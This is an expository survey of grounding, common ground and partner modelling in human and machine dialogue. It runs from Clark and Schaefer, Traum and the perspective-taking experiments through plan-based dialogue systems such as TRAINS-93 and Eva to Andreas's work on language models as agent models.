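1. *Continued attention*: the partner keeps looking and listening as before.
2. *A relevant next contribution*: the partner answers the question, or moves on in a way that makes sense only if they understood.
3. *Acknowledgement*: the partner nods or says "uh-huh".
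4. *Demonstration*: the partner shows what they understood, for example by paraphrasing it.
5. *Display*: the partner repeats some or all of the words.

The negative evidence a partner gives depends on how much of the utterance they took in. They may not notice that the speaker said anything, notice but not catch the words, or catch the words but not understand them. A partner who says "Pardon?" has noticed the utterance but not caught the words, and the speaker usually repeats all of it. When one speaker in the corpus asks what to do about "this boy" and the other replies "Duveen?", only the boy's identity is in doubt, and the first speaker settles it with "m". A partner who noticed nothing cannot give negative evidence, so if Ana closes the app before the assistant's message arrives, the assistant gets no sign from her that she missed it.

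Each piece of evidence is itself something the other person has to notice and understand, much as each of the two generals' acknowledgements needed another acknowledgement. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect each round to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one example, a speaker gives the book number "F six two", the partner repeats it, the first speaker says "yes", and the partner says "thanks very much" and moves on. People can stop after two or three rounds when they only need to understand each other well enough, whereas the generals needed a guarantee.

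Studies of the corpus indicate roughly how often people provide this evidence. In turns of 30 words or more, listeners gave an acknowledgement after a median of nine words. People who had asked a question followed the answer with something like "m" 50 per cent of the time on the telephone, but only 36 per cent of the time face to face. The difference is consistent with people sometimes nodding instead when they can see each other.

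However, the transcripts do not record nods or eye contact, so Clark and Schaefer could not check for continued attention, the evidence that is supposed to end many of these exchanges. The model is also hard to refute with smooth conversations, because almost any relevant remark counts as acceptance. It can still rule out acceptance, as when one speaker asks "what's his name then Charlie" and the other carries on about something else. Clark and Schaefer conclude that this question never became part of the conversation.

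### Traum's grounding acts

Clark and Schaefer can look at a whole transcript before deciding where a contribution ended, whereas a computer program has to decide during the conversation whether something is shared yet and what to do if it is not. Cohen and Levesque's theory gives the program a reason to confirm things, but Traum (1991), in *Towards a Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, objects that it does not explain what counts as a confirmation or how to recognise one.

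Traum (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, supplies a procedure for this. Its basic unit is the *discourse unit*, a piece of content that two people are trying to ground. They can do seven things to it. One of them *initiates* the unit and may *continue* it. Either can *acknowledge* what the other has said, *repair* it, *request a repair* or *request an acknowledgement*. The initiator can also *cancel* the unit. Each act moves the unit from one state to another:

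| State | Situation | Expected next step |
|---|---|---|
| S | Nobody has said anything yet | The initiator presents something |
| 1 | The initiator has presented something | The responder acknowledges it |
| 2 | The responder has asked for a repair | The initiator repairs it |
| 3 | The responder has made a repair | The initiator acknowledges the repair |
| 4 | The initiator has asked the responder for a repair | The responder repairs it |
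| F | The content is grounded | Someone starts a new unit |
| D | The initiator has abandoned the unit | Someone starts a new unit |

Suppose the assistant tells Ana, "Your train is cancelled." This initiates a unit and puts it in state 1. Ana has also booked a train home, so she asks "Which one?", a request for repair that moves the unit to state 2. The assistant replies "The 9:10 to Leeds", which returns the unit to state 1. When Ana says "oh, right", she acknowledges the news and the unit reaches state F. The assistant should mark the cancellation as shared only at this point. If Ana had instead answered "The 9:10, you mean?", she would have made the repair herself, and the unit would have been in state 3 until the assistant said yes. If she had not replied, the unit would have stayed in state 1, where the assistant could ask whether she had seen the message.

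The procedure depends on the program interpreting each act correctly. Traum compares conversation with the protocols that computers use to exchange data, in which the receiver also sends acknowledgements and can request a message again. Data packets have identification numbers, but a listener who says "uh-huh" does not specify which of several earlier remarks they understood. If Ana's "oh, right" was really about the platform, the assistant could therefore move the wrong unit to state F. Traum's procedure allows for such mistakes, because a later repair can reopen a unit that seemed grounded.

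Traum also avoids endless acknowledgements differently from Clark and Schaefer. He suggests that an utterance does not need an acknowledgement to the extent that it only responds to an earlier one. If Ana says "Oh, right. Is there a later one?", the assistant does not have to acknowledge "Oh, right", but it does have to show that it understood the question.

Coordinating understanding is a substantial part of conversation. In recorded dialogues in which people planned rail freight, about half of the utterances did this instead of dealing with the trains.

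### Understanding without agreeing

Suppose Ana replies, "But the station website says the 9:10 is running." She has understood the assistant, but she does not believe it. They now share the information that the assistant says the train is cancelled, but not the belief that it is cancelled.

Clark and Schaefer's "acceptance" covers only understanding. Traum distinguishes acknowledging an utterance from accepting it, where accepting means agreeing to a proposal or taking a piece of information as true. A partner model needs the same distinction. If an assistant tells Ana that the 9:10 train is cancelled, she may understand the message but not believe it. An assistant that marks the cancellation as shared once she shows she understood would go on to discuss later trains while she still intends to catch the 9:10.

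Understanding and acceptance are hard to tell apart because people use the same signals for both. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue* gives the example of someone who hears that Sue's house is on Chestnut Street and accepts this by repeating "on Chestnut St." People can also accept an assertion by saying "uh-huh" or going on to the next topic, and these responses are also evidence that they understood it.

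Repeating a speaker's words can also show that the listener has not yet accepted them. In an experiment reported in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), one person described a figure as a "person putting a shoe on". The other asked for more detail by replying "Putting a shoe on?" with a rising intonation. An assistant that reads typed messages may have only a question mark to help it recognize such a request, and people often leave question marks out.

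### How two people settle on a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs mainly wanted to know how grounding changes as people build up a history together. They had eight pairs of students do a matching task. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen with copies of the same 12 figures, which were black silhouettes made from simple shapes. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other, the matcher, could put her copies in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

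One director began by comparing a figure to someone ice skating, but with "two arms out in front". By the fourth round, this was "the ice skater". The other pairs changed in much the same way:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and a simple "okay" | 18% | 84% |

The pairs did more than get quicker at a familiar task. Within the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive position, possibly because there were fewer figures left to confuse with the right one. The number of remaining figures shrank in the same way in the sixth round, but there the decline was only 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the pairs now had descriptions they had both accepted, so it mattered less which other figures remained.

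Practice could still explain part of the change. A better test is to give the speaker a new partner. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, report that speakers then go back to longer descriptions, though not as long as their first ones. So the shortening depends only partly on what the speaker has established with a particular person.

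### The hidden candle

The matching task shows that people build up common ground, but not whether listeners use it as they interpret each phrase. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* by tracking listeners' eye movements. A listener and a "director", who worked for the experimenters, sat on opposite sides of a set of 16 compartments. Some were covered on the director's side, so only the listener could see inside them.

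In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles of different sizes, but the smallest was hidden from the director. When the director asked the listener to move "the small candle", he could only have meant the smaller of the two he could see. In a control condition, the hidden compartment contained something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey.

The 20 listeners often considered the hidden candle, or its equivalent in other arrangements. They looked at the hidden compartment for an average of 420 milliseconds when it contained a possible match and 178 when it did not. The median time they took to settle on the right object rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. They reached for the hidden object in 23 per cent of the test trials, and in most of those cases they moved it. This never happened in the control condition.

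Listeners in the first experiment may have lost track of what the director could see, so in a second experiment 40 new listeners hid the objects themselves at the start of each trial, and the covered compartments were always in the same places. They still reached for the hidden object in 20 per cent of the test trials. Rubio Fernandez (2017) notes that listeners have shown the same tendency in a long series of studies.

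Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes interpret a phrase from their own point of view, then use what they know about the speaker to correct the result. They suggest this is a sensible shortcut because it takes little effort, speakers usually choose words that suit their listeners, and a speaker can object if the listener picks up the wrong thing.

These results rule out the idea that listeners consider only what is shared, but, as Keysar and colleagues acknowledge, they do not rule out an early effect of common ground. In the five seconds before the crucial instruction in the second experiment, listeners looked more at shared objects than at hidden ones, which suggests they already expected the director to mention something shared. The hidden candle was also especially tempting because it was the smallest of the three, so from the listener's side it fitted the words "small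 candle" better than the correct one did.

The design is also limited because its control condition replaced the hidden candle with a monkey. That comparison shows that a hidden candle is distracting, but not whether hiding it made it less distracting. Testing this would require comparing the hidden candle with the same candle in full view of both people. *Unconfounding Common Ground* had recommended this kind of comparison, in which the only change is whether the information is shared.

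### Evidence that listeners use common ground early

Hanna, Trueswell and colleagues (1997) made such a comparison in *Consulting Common Ground During Referential Interpretation*. Each listener put a "secret shape" on a board that the speaker could not see. When it matched the shape the speaker was referring to, listeners took longer to find the right one and often glanced at their secret shape. The preliminary conclusion, close to Keysar's, was that common ground was quickly available but did not restrict interpretation at first.

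Six years later, three of the same researchers published a fuller study that points the other way, *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003). In it, a speaker might ask the listener to put a blue circle above "the red triangle" when the listener could see two red triangles. If both triangles were shared, listeners were equally likely to look at either. If one was secret, known only to the listener, they looked more at the shared one from the earliest moments. They still looked at the secret triangle more than at an unrelated secret shape, so common ground influenced the search without completely controlling it.

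People might consult common ground only when they notice a problem, such as the ambiguity of "the red triangle" for the listener. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, therefore used unambiguous instructions, such as "pick up the big duck". The listener could see a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box.

People tend to call an object "big" when there is a smaller one of the same kind. Suppose a listener sees a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. If the speaker can see all four objects, "big" could refer to either the big duck or the big box, and the listener has to wait for the noun. But if the small box is hidden from the speaker, the speaker has no reason to call the other box "big". A listener who takes this into account can guess that the speaker means the big duck before hearing the noun.

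The 16 listeners did this. Their looks to the duck began to lag 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of the word "big" when all four objects were shared, but not when the small box was hidden. It takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds to plan and begin an eye movement, so they were using the speaker's point of view almost as soon as they could have used any information. After identifying the duck, they looked at the hidden object more when it was the small box than when it was something unrelated, so they had not simply ignored the hidden box.

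The experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Keysar's hidden candle fitted the speaker's words better than the candle the speaker meant, Hanna's secret triangle fitted them as well as the intended one, and Heller's small box did not fit them at all. Listeners made the most mistakes in Keysar's experiment. We would expect this if common ground is one source of evidence among several, and a very good match with the words can temporarily outweigh it. However, the experiments used different tasks and small groups of listeners, so comparing them supports this explanation but does not establish it.

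### A default or a constraint

Suppose the assistant has told Ana about two later trains, the 9:40 and the 10:10. It has since found a 10:40 but has not mentioned it. Ana writes, "Book the latest one." She presumably means the 10:10, because she doesn't know about the 10:40, just as Keysar's director didn't know about the hidden candle.

If the assistant's partner model is a low-effort default that it corrects on error, the assistant first interprets the message using everything it knows and arrives at the 10:40. It then checks whether Ana could have meant that train, finds that she does not know about it, and switches to the 10:10. If the partner model is a constant constraint, the assistant gives the 10:40 little or no weight from the start. Both designs lead to the right ticket, but the first does so only if the assistant checks before buying, whereas Keysar's listeners could correct a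 mistake afterward by putting the candle back.

People seem to use common ground both to prevent mistakes and to correct them. Hanna's and Heller's results are hard to explain if common ground only corrects mistakes, and Keysar's are hard to explain if it always prevents them. An early effect of common ground also doesn't prove that people keep a dedicated record of what they share. Heller and Brown-Schmidt describe a rival theory in which ordinary memory explains much of the effect, because seeing a familiar partner reminds people of what they have done and discussed together.

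Heller and Brown-Schmidt argue that a record of common ground would not be enough. In their theory, people keep separate representations of what they know and what their partner knows, and continuously compare the two. Differences matter as much as similarities, because people usually state what only they know and ask about what only their partner knows. An assistant that stored only shared information could not represent Ana's false belief that the 9:10 runs, and would have no reason to tell her about the cancellation.

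## Dialogue systems with explicit partner models

Some of the earliest conversational programs recorded more than what they shared with a user. Perrault, Allen and Cohen's *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978) requires a program to keep its own beliefs and goals separate from those it attributes to its user. The program must be able to represent the user as believing a proposition, disbelieving it or having no view on it, regardless of which position the program itself takes.

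It also has to represent that the user knows something it does not know itself. Suppose a program wants to find out which gate a train leaves from. If $B_U$ means "the user believes", there are two things it might have stored:

$$\exists x\, B_U(\text{gate}=x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad B_U(\exists x\ \text{gate}=x).$$

In the left-hand formula, there is a particular gate that the user believes the train leaves from, while in the right-hand formula the user believes only that it leaves from some gate. Asking the user for the gate makes sense only if the left-hand formula is true, and the program can store that formula without knowing which gate it is.

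A program called OSCAR used such a model to decide what to say. If its goal is to get someone inside a room to open the door, and according to its model that person doesn't know where the key is, it can plan to say "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." It doesn't need the second sentence if the person already knows where the key is.

### From an utterance to a plan

To understand someone else's utterance, a program has to reason in the opposite direction, from what they said to the plan that led them to say it. Researchers call this *plan recognition*. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), explain it with a traveller who asks a station clerk "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The clerk answers "Yes, at 3:15", after reasoning as follows:

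1. Taken literally, the question means that the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true. So the traveller probably wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk has to know the time in order to tell her. Someone who wants the precondition of an action to hold may want the action too, so she probably wants the clerk to tell her.
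4. If the clerk tells her, she will know the time. So that is probably what she wants.

The clerk then looks for obstacles, which are goals in the plan that the traveller cannot easily achieve without help. The traveller does not know whether the clerk knows the time, and she does not know the time herself. "Yes" removes the first obstacle and "at 3:15" removes the second.

None of these steps is logically valid. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), write the rule behind step 2 as

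$$B_S W_A(\text{KNOWIF}(A,P)) \;\Rightarrow\; B_S W_A(P),$$

where $B_S$ means that the clerk believes something, $W_A$ means that the traveller wants it, and KNOWIF(A, P) means that she knows whether P is true. A twin rule leads to the conclusion that she wants P to be *false*. The program therefore gives each candidate plan a score, which it divides when the rules lead in incompatible directions. It lowers the score of a plan whose preconditions are false, or whose effects have already come about. This is why it does not take "Can you pass the salt?" as a question about ability. Both people already know the answer, so the program keeps going until it reaches a plan in which the speaker gets the salt.

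The program also reasons in the other direction, starting from what people at a station usually want. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, a passenger in Toronto says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The clerk expects passengers either to board departing trains or to meet arriving ones. Only a departing train would have Windsor as its destination, so this passenger wants to board. She knows the time but probably not the gate, so the clerk answers "Gate 8". If she asks "When is the Windsor train?", she could be boarding a train to Windsor or meeting one from there, so the program plans a clarifying question, "The train to Windsor?"

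The clerk can reach the answer "Yes, at 3:15" in two ways. The traveller may have asked a plain yes/no question, and the clerk added the time to be helpful. Or she may have *intended* the clerk to follow the four steps, in which case she was indirectly asking for the time. A parent leaving a child at the station could use the same words and want only a "yes". To represent the indirect request, the program applies the same rules inside another layer of belief and desire, in which the clerk believes that the traveller wants the clerk to recognise what she wants. If the clerk cannot give the time, the distinction determines whether answering yes or no is enough or the clerk should also explain why the time is unavailable.

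With this approach, the program does not need a list of phrases that count as requests. It can explain why "I want the salt" works as a request and "Do I want the salt?" does not, since nobody learns what they want by asking someone else. Allen's program, which simulated the clerk, could handle all the examples in the 1980 paper. But the setting made this much easier, because exchanges at a station are short and the clerk had only a few goals to choose from. Perrault and colleagues also left out obligations and feelings, and considered only conversations in which two people cooperate on a single overall goal.

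### Plans that rest on a mistake

One of Allen's rules allows a system to infer that a user wants to perform an action if the user wants P and P is a precondition of that action. Pollack, in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors* (1986), asks who is supposed to believe that P is a precondition. If only the system believes it, the user may have a different plan in mind, and if the user believes it, the system needs a way to find this out. Allen's program had a single list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and treated this list as the beliefs of both parties. Such a program has no good way to answer a user whose plan rests on a false belief.

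Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind. She imagines planning to find out how her friend Kathy is by ringing the hospital. If Kathy has already gone home, the plan will fail, but Pollack still has it. An agent G has, at time $t_1$, a *simple plan* to do $\alpha_n$ at $t_2$ by doing $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}$ when

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{(i)}\quad & \text{BEL}(G,\ \text{EXEC}(\alpha_i, G, t_2),\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n;\\
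\text{(ii)}\quad & \text{BEL}(G,\ \text{GEN}(\alpha_i, \alpha_{i+1}, G, t_2),\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n-1;\\
\text{(iii)}\quad & \text{INT}(G,\ \alpha_i,\ t_2,\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n;\\
\text{(iv)}\quad & \text{INT}(G,\ \text{by}(\alpha_i, \alpha_{i+1}),\ t_2,\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n-1.
\end{aligned}$$

In words, G believes that she can do each act and that each act *generates* the next. She intends to do each act and to do it as a way of doing the next. One act generates another if doing the first is all it takes to do the second. For example, typing a delete command can generate deleting a message. Selecting the message beforehand only *enables* the deletion, because the user still has to type the command. Simple plans leave out enabling acts.

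The definition does not require G's beliefs to be true, so a system can attribute a plan to a user and then compare each belief in the plan with its own beliefs. In Pollack's main example, a user asks how to set the permissions on his mail file so that only faculty members can read it, because he wants to stop Tom from reading it.

| What the system believes | Fault in the plan | Content of a suitable reply |
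|---|---|---|
| The setting exists and will keep Tom out | None | The command |
| There is no such setting | Clause (i): the user cannot do the act | There is no such setting, but a password-protected directory would work |
| The setting exists, but Tom is the system manager and can read everything | Clause (ii): the act does not generate the goal | The command, with a warning that it will not stop Tom |
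| There is no such setting, and it would not stop Tom anyway | Both | Both problems |

Ana's plan to take the 9:10 has a fault of the first kind, because she believes she can catch a train that is not running. If the train were running but did not stop at Leeds, the fault would be in clause (ii), and she would need a different correction.

Sometimes a system cannot find any plan behind a question, even a faulty one. If someone wants to talk to Kathy and asks for the hospital's number, a listener who knows that Kathy has left can see that the person thinks she is still there. If the person instead asks how to stand on their head, the listener cannot see how that would help them talk to Kathy, and the natural reply is "Huh?"

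Pollack built the model into SPIRIT, a small demonstration program that answers questions about computer mail. SPIRIT assumes that its beliefs are complete and correct. Pollack considers this reasonable for a program that answers questions, but not for conversation in general. An assistant that made the same assumption with an out-of-date timetable would tell users they were wrong when they were right.

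### Plans that two people make together

In SPIRIT, the user has a plan and the program only inspects it. Grosz and Sidner (1988), in *Plans for Discourse*, object that earlier research on plan recognition generally treated speaker and hearer as master and slave. The speaker had the desires and the plan, and the hearer had to work out the plan and help carry it out. Grosz and Sidner suspect that researchers came to assume this by concentrating on single exchanges. In a longer conversation, two people often develop a plan that neither had at the start.

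Their second complaint is about the idea that a speaker intends the hearer to intend something. Earlier models used this idea without defining it, and several philosophers hold that people can intend only their own actions. Velleman's worry about the sofa was similar.

Two individual plans also don't add up to a shared plan. In one example, a child with blue blocks and a child with green blocks decide to build a tower of both colours. They have one plan for the tower, and each will do part of the work. The first child is not planning a blue tower with gaps where someone else's green blocks will fit.

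Grosz and Sidner call this a *SharedPlan*. Let $\alpha_j$ stand for any of the acts that make up a joint action A, and $G_j$ for whichever of the two agents performs that act. The agents have a SharedPlan to do A when:

1. they mutually believe that each $G_j$ can do $\alpha_j$;
2. they mutually believe that these acts, done in the right way, amount to doing A;
3. they mutually believe that each $G_j$ intends to do $\alpha_j$;
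4. they mutually believe that each $G_j$ intends to do A by doing $\alpha_j$;
5. each $G_j$ does intend to do $\alpha_j$; and
6. each $G_j$ does intend to do A by doing $\alpha_j$.

The last two conditions are necessary because mutual beliefs can be false. The second condition varies with the task. Two people lifting a piano must lift their ends at the same moment, but two people laying a table can put out the plates and cutlery at different times. Opening a door may require one act to follow another. In some SharedPlans only one partner acts, as when a user asks a computer operator to mount a tape.

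People build up a SharedPlan by talking. If one person says "I want to lift the piano" to someone cooperative, both can normally assume that she wants them to make a SharedPlan for it. The other can agree, or decline by saying "I hurt my back." Once they are working on the plan, someone who learns that her partner wants her to do something will normally form the intention to do it if she believes that she can and that it would help the plan. This explains how "You get that end" can lead the hearer to form an intention without the speaker having to intend it for her.

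The definition requires many mutual beliefs that people never state in conversation. Grosz and Sidner reply that people who know they are making a SharedPlan can infer these beliefs unless they have evidence to the contrary. This keeps conversations short, but the inference can fail. For example, Ana and her assistant might each wrongly infer a mutual belief that the other will buy the ticket.

### What Grosz and Kraus changed

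Grosz and Kraus (1996) argue in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* that the first definition had three faults. It broke every joint action directly into acts by individuals, did not commit people to their partner's success, and did not properly cover people who have agreed to do something but have yet to work out how.

In the revised theory's main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. A SharedPlan can now contain individual plans and smaller SharedPlans, such as the one for dessert. Any of these plans can be partial. For example, Kate may have chosen mushroom puffs but not a recipe, so her plan includes an intention to find one. The theory also covers larger groups and people who hire someone else to do part of the work.

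To supply the missing commitment, Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. Dan cannot intend to make the appetiser, because that is Kate's job, but he can intend that she be able to make it. This intention stops him from planning to use the pan she needs and may lead him to help her, but it does not make him plan how to make mushroom puffs. They argue that people with such plans will be responsive to each other, committed to the activity and ready to support each other, as Bratman requires of shared cooperative activity.

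The revised definitions are much more complicated, and Grosz and Kraus intend them as a specification for designers, not for programs to run directly. The definitions also require agents to believe they will succeed in whatever they intend to do. Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that this requirement is too strong.

### Conversations within conversations

Lochbaum's *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (1998) uses the revised theory to interpret *subdialogues*, parts of a conversation that have their own purpose. In one example, a user editing a diagram on a screen says she cannot fit a new item below an existing one, and asks the system to move the existing one up. She has paused her editing to fix a problem that prevents it. A system that misses this may infer that she misunderstands how to edit the diagram. If it recognises that she needs space but misses the connection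 with her earlier request, it may clear the screen, removing the item she wants to build on.

Lochbaum's procedure treats every utterance as a contribution to an unfinished SharedPlan. When a partner says something, the listener:

1. assumes it is now mutually believed that the partner believes what they said;
2. decides whether the remark starts a smaller SharedPlan within the current one, completes the current one, or contributes to it in some other way;
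3. checks whether they agree with the partner about this; and
4. if so, signals agreement and updates their record of the plan, and if not, asks a question or objects.

In another example, two people who maintain a computer network agree to divert traffic away from an overloaded switch. One asks which nodes they could divert it to, which starts a subdialogue to identify a node. To reroute the traffic, they need the node's name, such as "node41". A description such as "the node with the lightest traffic" would only partly answer the question.

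*Models of Plans to Support Communication* (Lochbaum, Grosz and Sidner, 1990) uses an earlier version of the same dialogue, which shows how shared knowledge of methods makes a reply more helpful. The manager asks what kind of switch they have. Her colleague realises that she may be choosing between replacing the switch and adding capacity to it. He names the switch's model, which normally allows extra capacity, and adds that this one is already full. She replies, "OK, then let's replace it".

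The procedure is weakest at its first step, which assumes that the listener heard and understood the remark, an assumption Clark and Schaefer rejected. Lochbaum's listener can ask a question if they cannot see why a remark is relevant, but they will not notice that they misheard a remark if what they heard fits the plan. A practical system would need something like Traum's grounding acts before step 1.

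### Filling in what the partner has not said

Nobody tells a conversational partner everything they believe, so a program has to fill in the rest. Yorick Wilks and Afzal Ballim designed their program ViewGen, which dates from the late 1980s, to assume that other people believe what it believes unless it has evidence that they do not. To construct a partner's view of a topic, it proceeds roughly as follows:

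1. It gathers its own beliefs about the topic.
2. It gathers what it has already recorded about the partner's beliefs on the topic, including what it knows about people of that kind.
3. It copies its own beliefs into the partner's viewpoint, except where they conflict with something already there.
4. It holds back specialised beliefs, such as a doctor's knowledge of a rare disease, unless it has evidence that this partner shares them.
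5. If it needs the partner's view of someone else's beliefs, it repeats the procedure inside the partner's viewpoint.

The program builds a viewpoint only when the conversation requires one, so it does not have to store every combination of nested beliefs in advance.

This works well for ordinary background knowledge, such as the fact that Leeds has a railway station, but it can fail for news, such as the cancellation of the 9:10. If the assistant has no record of Ana's beliefs about that train, step 3 will copy the assistant's own belief into its model of her, as if she already knew about the cancellation. If she says "I'll take the 9:10, then", the assistant has evidence that she doesn't know and can correct its model. If she says nothing, it may never tell her. A designer could prevent this error by having step 4 treat anything the assistant has just looked up as specialised knowledge.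 Keysar's listeners, who reached for a candle that the director could not see, seem to have relied on a default similar to step 3.

### How deep the nesting has to go

Perrault and colleagues derive how deeply a program must nest beliefs from what it has to do. A program needs two levels to disagree with a user, one for what it believes and one for what it believes the user believes. It needs at least three to lie, because it must also track what the user believes that the program believes. Deeper nesting is possible in theory, but they say three levels are typically enough if the program stores mutual belief as a circular structure, like the reflexive form of common ground.

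Taylor, Carletta and Mellish argued in 1996 that cooperative dialogue seldom needs deeply nested beliefs. The example of lying suggests one reason. A liar has to preserve a difference between what she believes and what her victim thinks she believes, but cooperative partners have no reason to, and whoever notices such a difference can remove it by speaking up. In the Roxy example, Ann could say "I mean *Monkey Business*", and both could then treat the film as mutually known without examining the levels in between.

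Deeper levels sometimes arise between cooperative partners. If Ana thinks the assistant has checked the 9:10, she may take its silence as confirmation that the train runs. The assistant needs three levels to represent this: it believes that she believes that it believes the train runs. But it should tell her about the cancellation, and two levels are enough to give it a reason to do so. The argument for stopping at two levels is less convincing for negotiation or confidential information, where one side may want a difference in beliefs to continue.

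### TRAINS-93

TRAINS-93, a system from the University of Rochester, helped a human manager plan rail freight. It pointed out problems with the plan, described the current situation, and sent the finished plan to the train engineers and factories that would carry it out in a simulated world.

The system kept separate records of the plan it was considering privately, the steps that either party had proposed, and the plan that both had accepted. If the manager suggested using a particular engine, the system could record this as a proposal it had understood but not yet accepted while it checked whether the engine was available. It would treat the step as shared only after accepting the suggestion. The system used Traum's grounding acts to track whether each party had understood the other.

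A plan under discussion is often incomplete, and the two parties may disagree about whether it will work. Ferguson (1995), who describes the system's plan reasoner, therefore treats a plan as an *argument* that a course of action will achieve certain goals under certain conditions. Like other arguments, it can have gaps, and either party can challenge it with new information. Ferguson and Allen's *Generic Plan Recognition for Dialogue Systems* (1993) represents plans as graphs and uses them for several kinds of plan recognition that came up in the project's recorded dialogues.

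### Eva books a vaccination

Eva (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) combines many of these ideas and talks with users in real time through an animated avatar. Cohen also worked on OSCAR and on the joint persistent goal. Eva infers what a user is trying to do and adopts the user's goals as its own, provided they do not conflict with its other goals and obligations. It then looks for obstacles and plans how to remove them. It treats talking as one kind of action among others, so the same planner can decide to ask a question or make a booking.

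In the main example, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Like the station clerk, Eva infers that she wants to know which centres there are, go to one, and get vaccinated. It tells her about a pharmacy six miles away and how to get there. If it gives its guess about her goal a probability below 0.6, it also asks whether she would like to be vaccinated, and in this example she says yes.

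Cohen and Galescu hold that collaboration involves mutual beliefs and joint intentions as well as helpfulness. Under Cohen and Levesque's theory, Eva's question and the user's "yes" could give them a joint persistent goal of getting the user vaccinated, if both understand the exchange that way. Eva then has to find out whether the user can be vaccinated, and uses its beliefs about who knows what to decide whom to ask.

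| What Eva needs to know | Who it believes knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pharmacy has vaccine | The pharmacy | Asks the pharmacy, and trusts the answer |
| Whether the user is eligible | The user, who knows her age and occupation | Asks her age, then her occupation |
| When she wants the appointment | The user, by default | Asks her for a date |

When Eva asks the user her age, the user wants to know why. Eva examines its plan, finds the goal that led to the question, and explains that it needs to determine whether she is eligible. It then apologises for having to ask again and repeats the question, because explaining it did not achieve Eva's persistent goal of finding out her age.

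The user is 45, so under the rules in the example she qualifies only if she is an essential worker. She says she is a teacher, and Eva tells her that she is eligible. When Eva asks for a date, the user replies "Monday the earliest time available". Eva treats this as a condition the appointment must meet, finds that the earliest time is 9 am, and offers to book it. Once she accepts, Eva books the appointment and tells her it has done so. This last step also fits Cohen and Levesque's theory.

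Eva already includes a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which its designers trained to translate what users say into logical formulas. They started with stilted sentences generated from the formulas, which people and software then paraphrased into more natural language. The model handles variations in wording, while the logical part reasons about beliefs and intentions. In the SOTOPIA-TOM experiments on workplace secrets, by contrast, a prompting method had the language model itself track the other agents' beliefs.

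### What hand-built models cost and provide

Before Eva can help with a task, someone has to describe the relevant actions, their preconditions and their effects. Cohen and Galescu call this a major requirement for building such a system. The planner is general, but Eva could not help Ana until someone had described train travel, including the fact that Ana cannot take a cancelled train.

The designers also have to anticipate what people do with words. Perrault and colleagues limited themselves to requests and statements because promises would require a theory of obligation, and warnings a notion of danger. They end with the example of a secretary who announces a call from the tax authorities and whose boss replies, "I'm not here." The secretary understands at once, but a program that takes the sentence literally has to explain a plainly false statement. Perrault and colleagues did not know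 how much tolerance the program would need to find the right interpretation. Eva can also make offers and recommendations, greet people and express emotions, but each of these needs its own formal definition.

Some of Eva's advantages have shrunk since 2023. Cohen and Galescu compare it mainly with systems that fill in fixed slots, such as the time of a reservation, and that have great difficulty with an answer like "not before 11am". Today's assistants based on large language models usually handle such answers easily, without a formal description of the task.

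Explanations remain a stronger reason to build an explicit model. When Eva explains why it asked for the user's age, it reports the goal it actually derived the question from. If a designer had entered the wrong age limit, the explanation would help someone find the mistake. It would help less if the neural network had mistranslated the user's words, because Eva would then accurately explain a plan based on something the user never said.

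An explicit model is also easier to inspect and correct, since a developer can look up an entry such as "Ana believes the 9:10 runs". With a large language model, researchers first have to find out whether the network represents such a belief.

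## What language models represent about other people's beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text, without instructing it to keep a model of any person.

### How predicting text could produce a model of the author

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network trained to predict text may learn to model the people who wrote it. If a passage begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", grammar and general knowledge are of limited help in predicting what comes next. A network will do better if it can infer what else a person who believes this is likely to believe. The internet is full of contradictions, but a single document usually comes from someone with fairly consistent opinions, so clues about the author help predict the text.

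Andreas makes two claims about language models:

- **C1 (representation):** while predicting text, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of its author and of the people it mentions.
- **C2 (causal work):** these representations then influence what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind influences what they say.

Evidence for C1 is not enough for C2, because a network could contain information about an author that it never uses.

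Andreas demonstrates both with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote like that type 89 per cent of the time.

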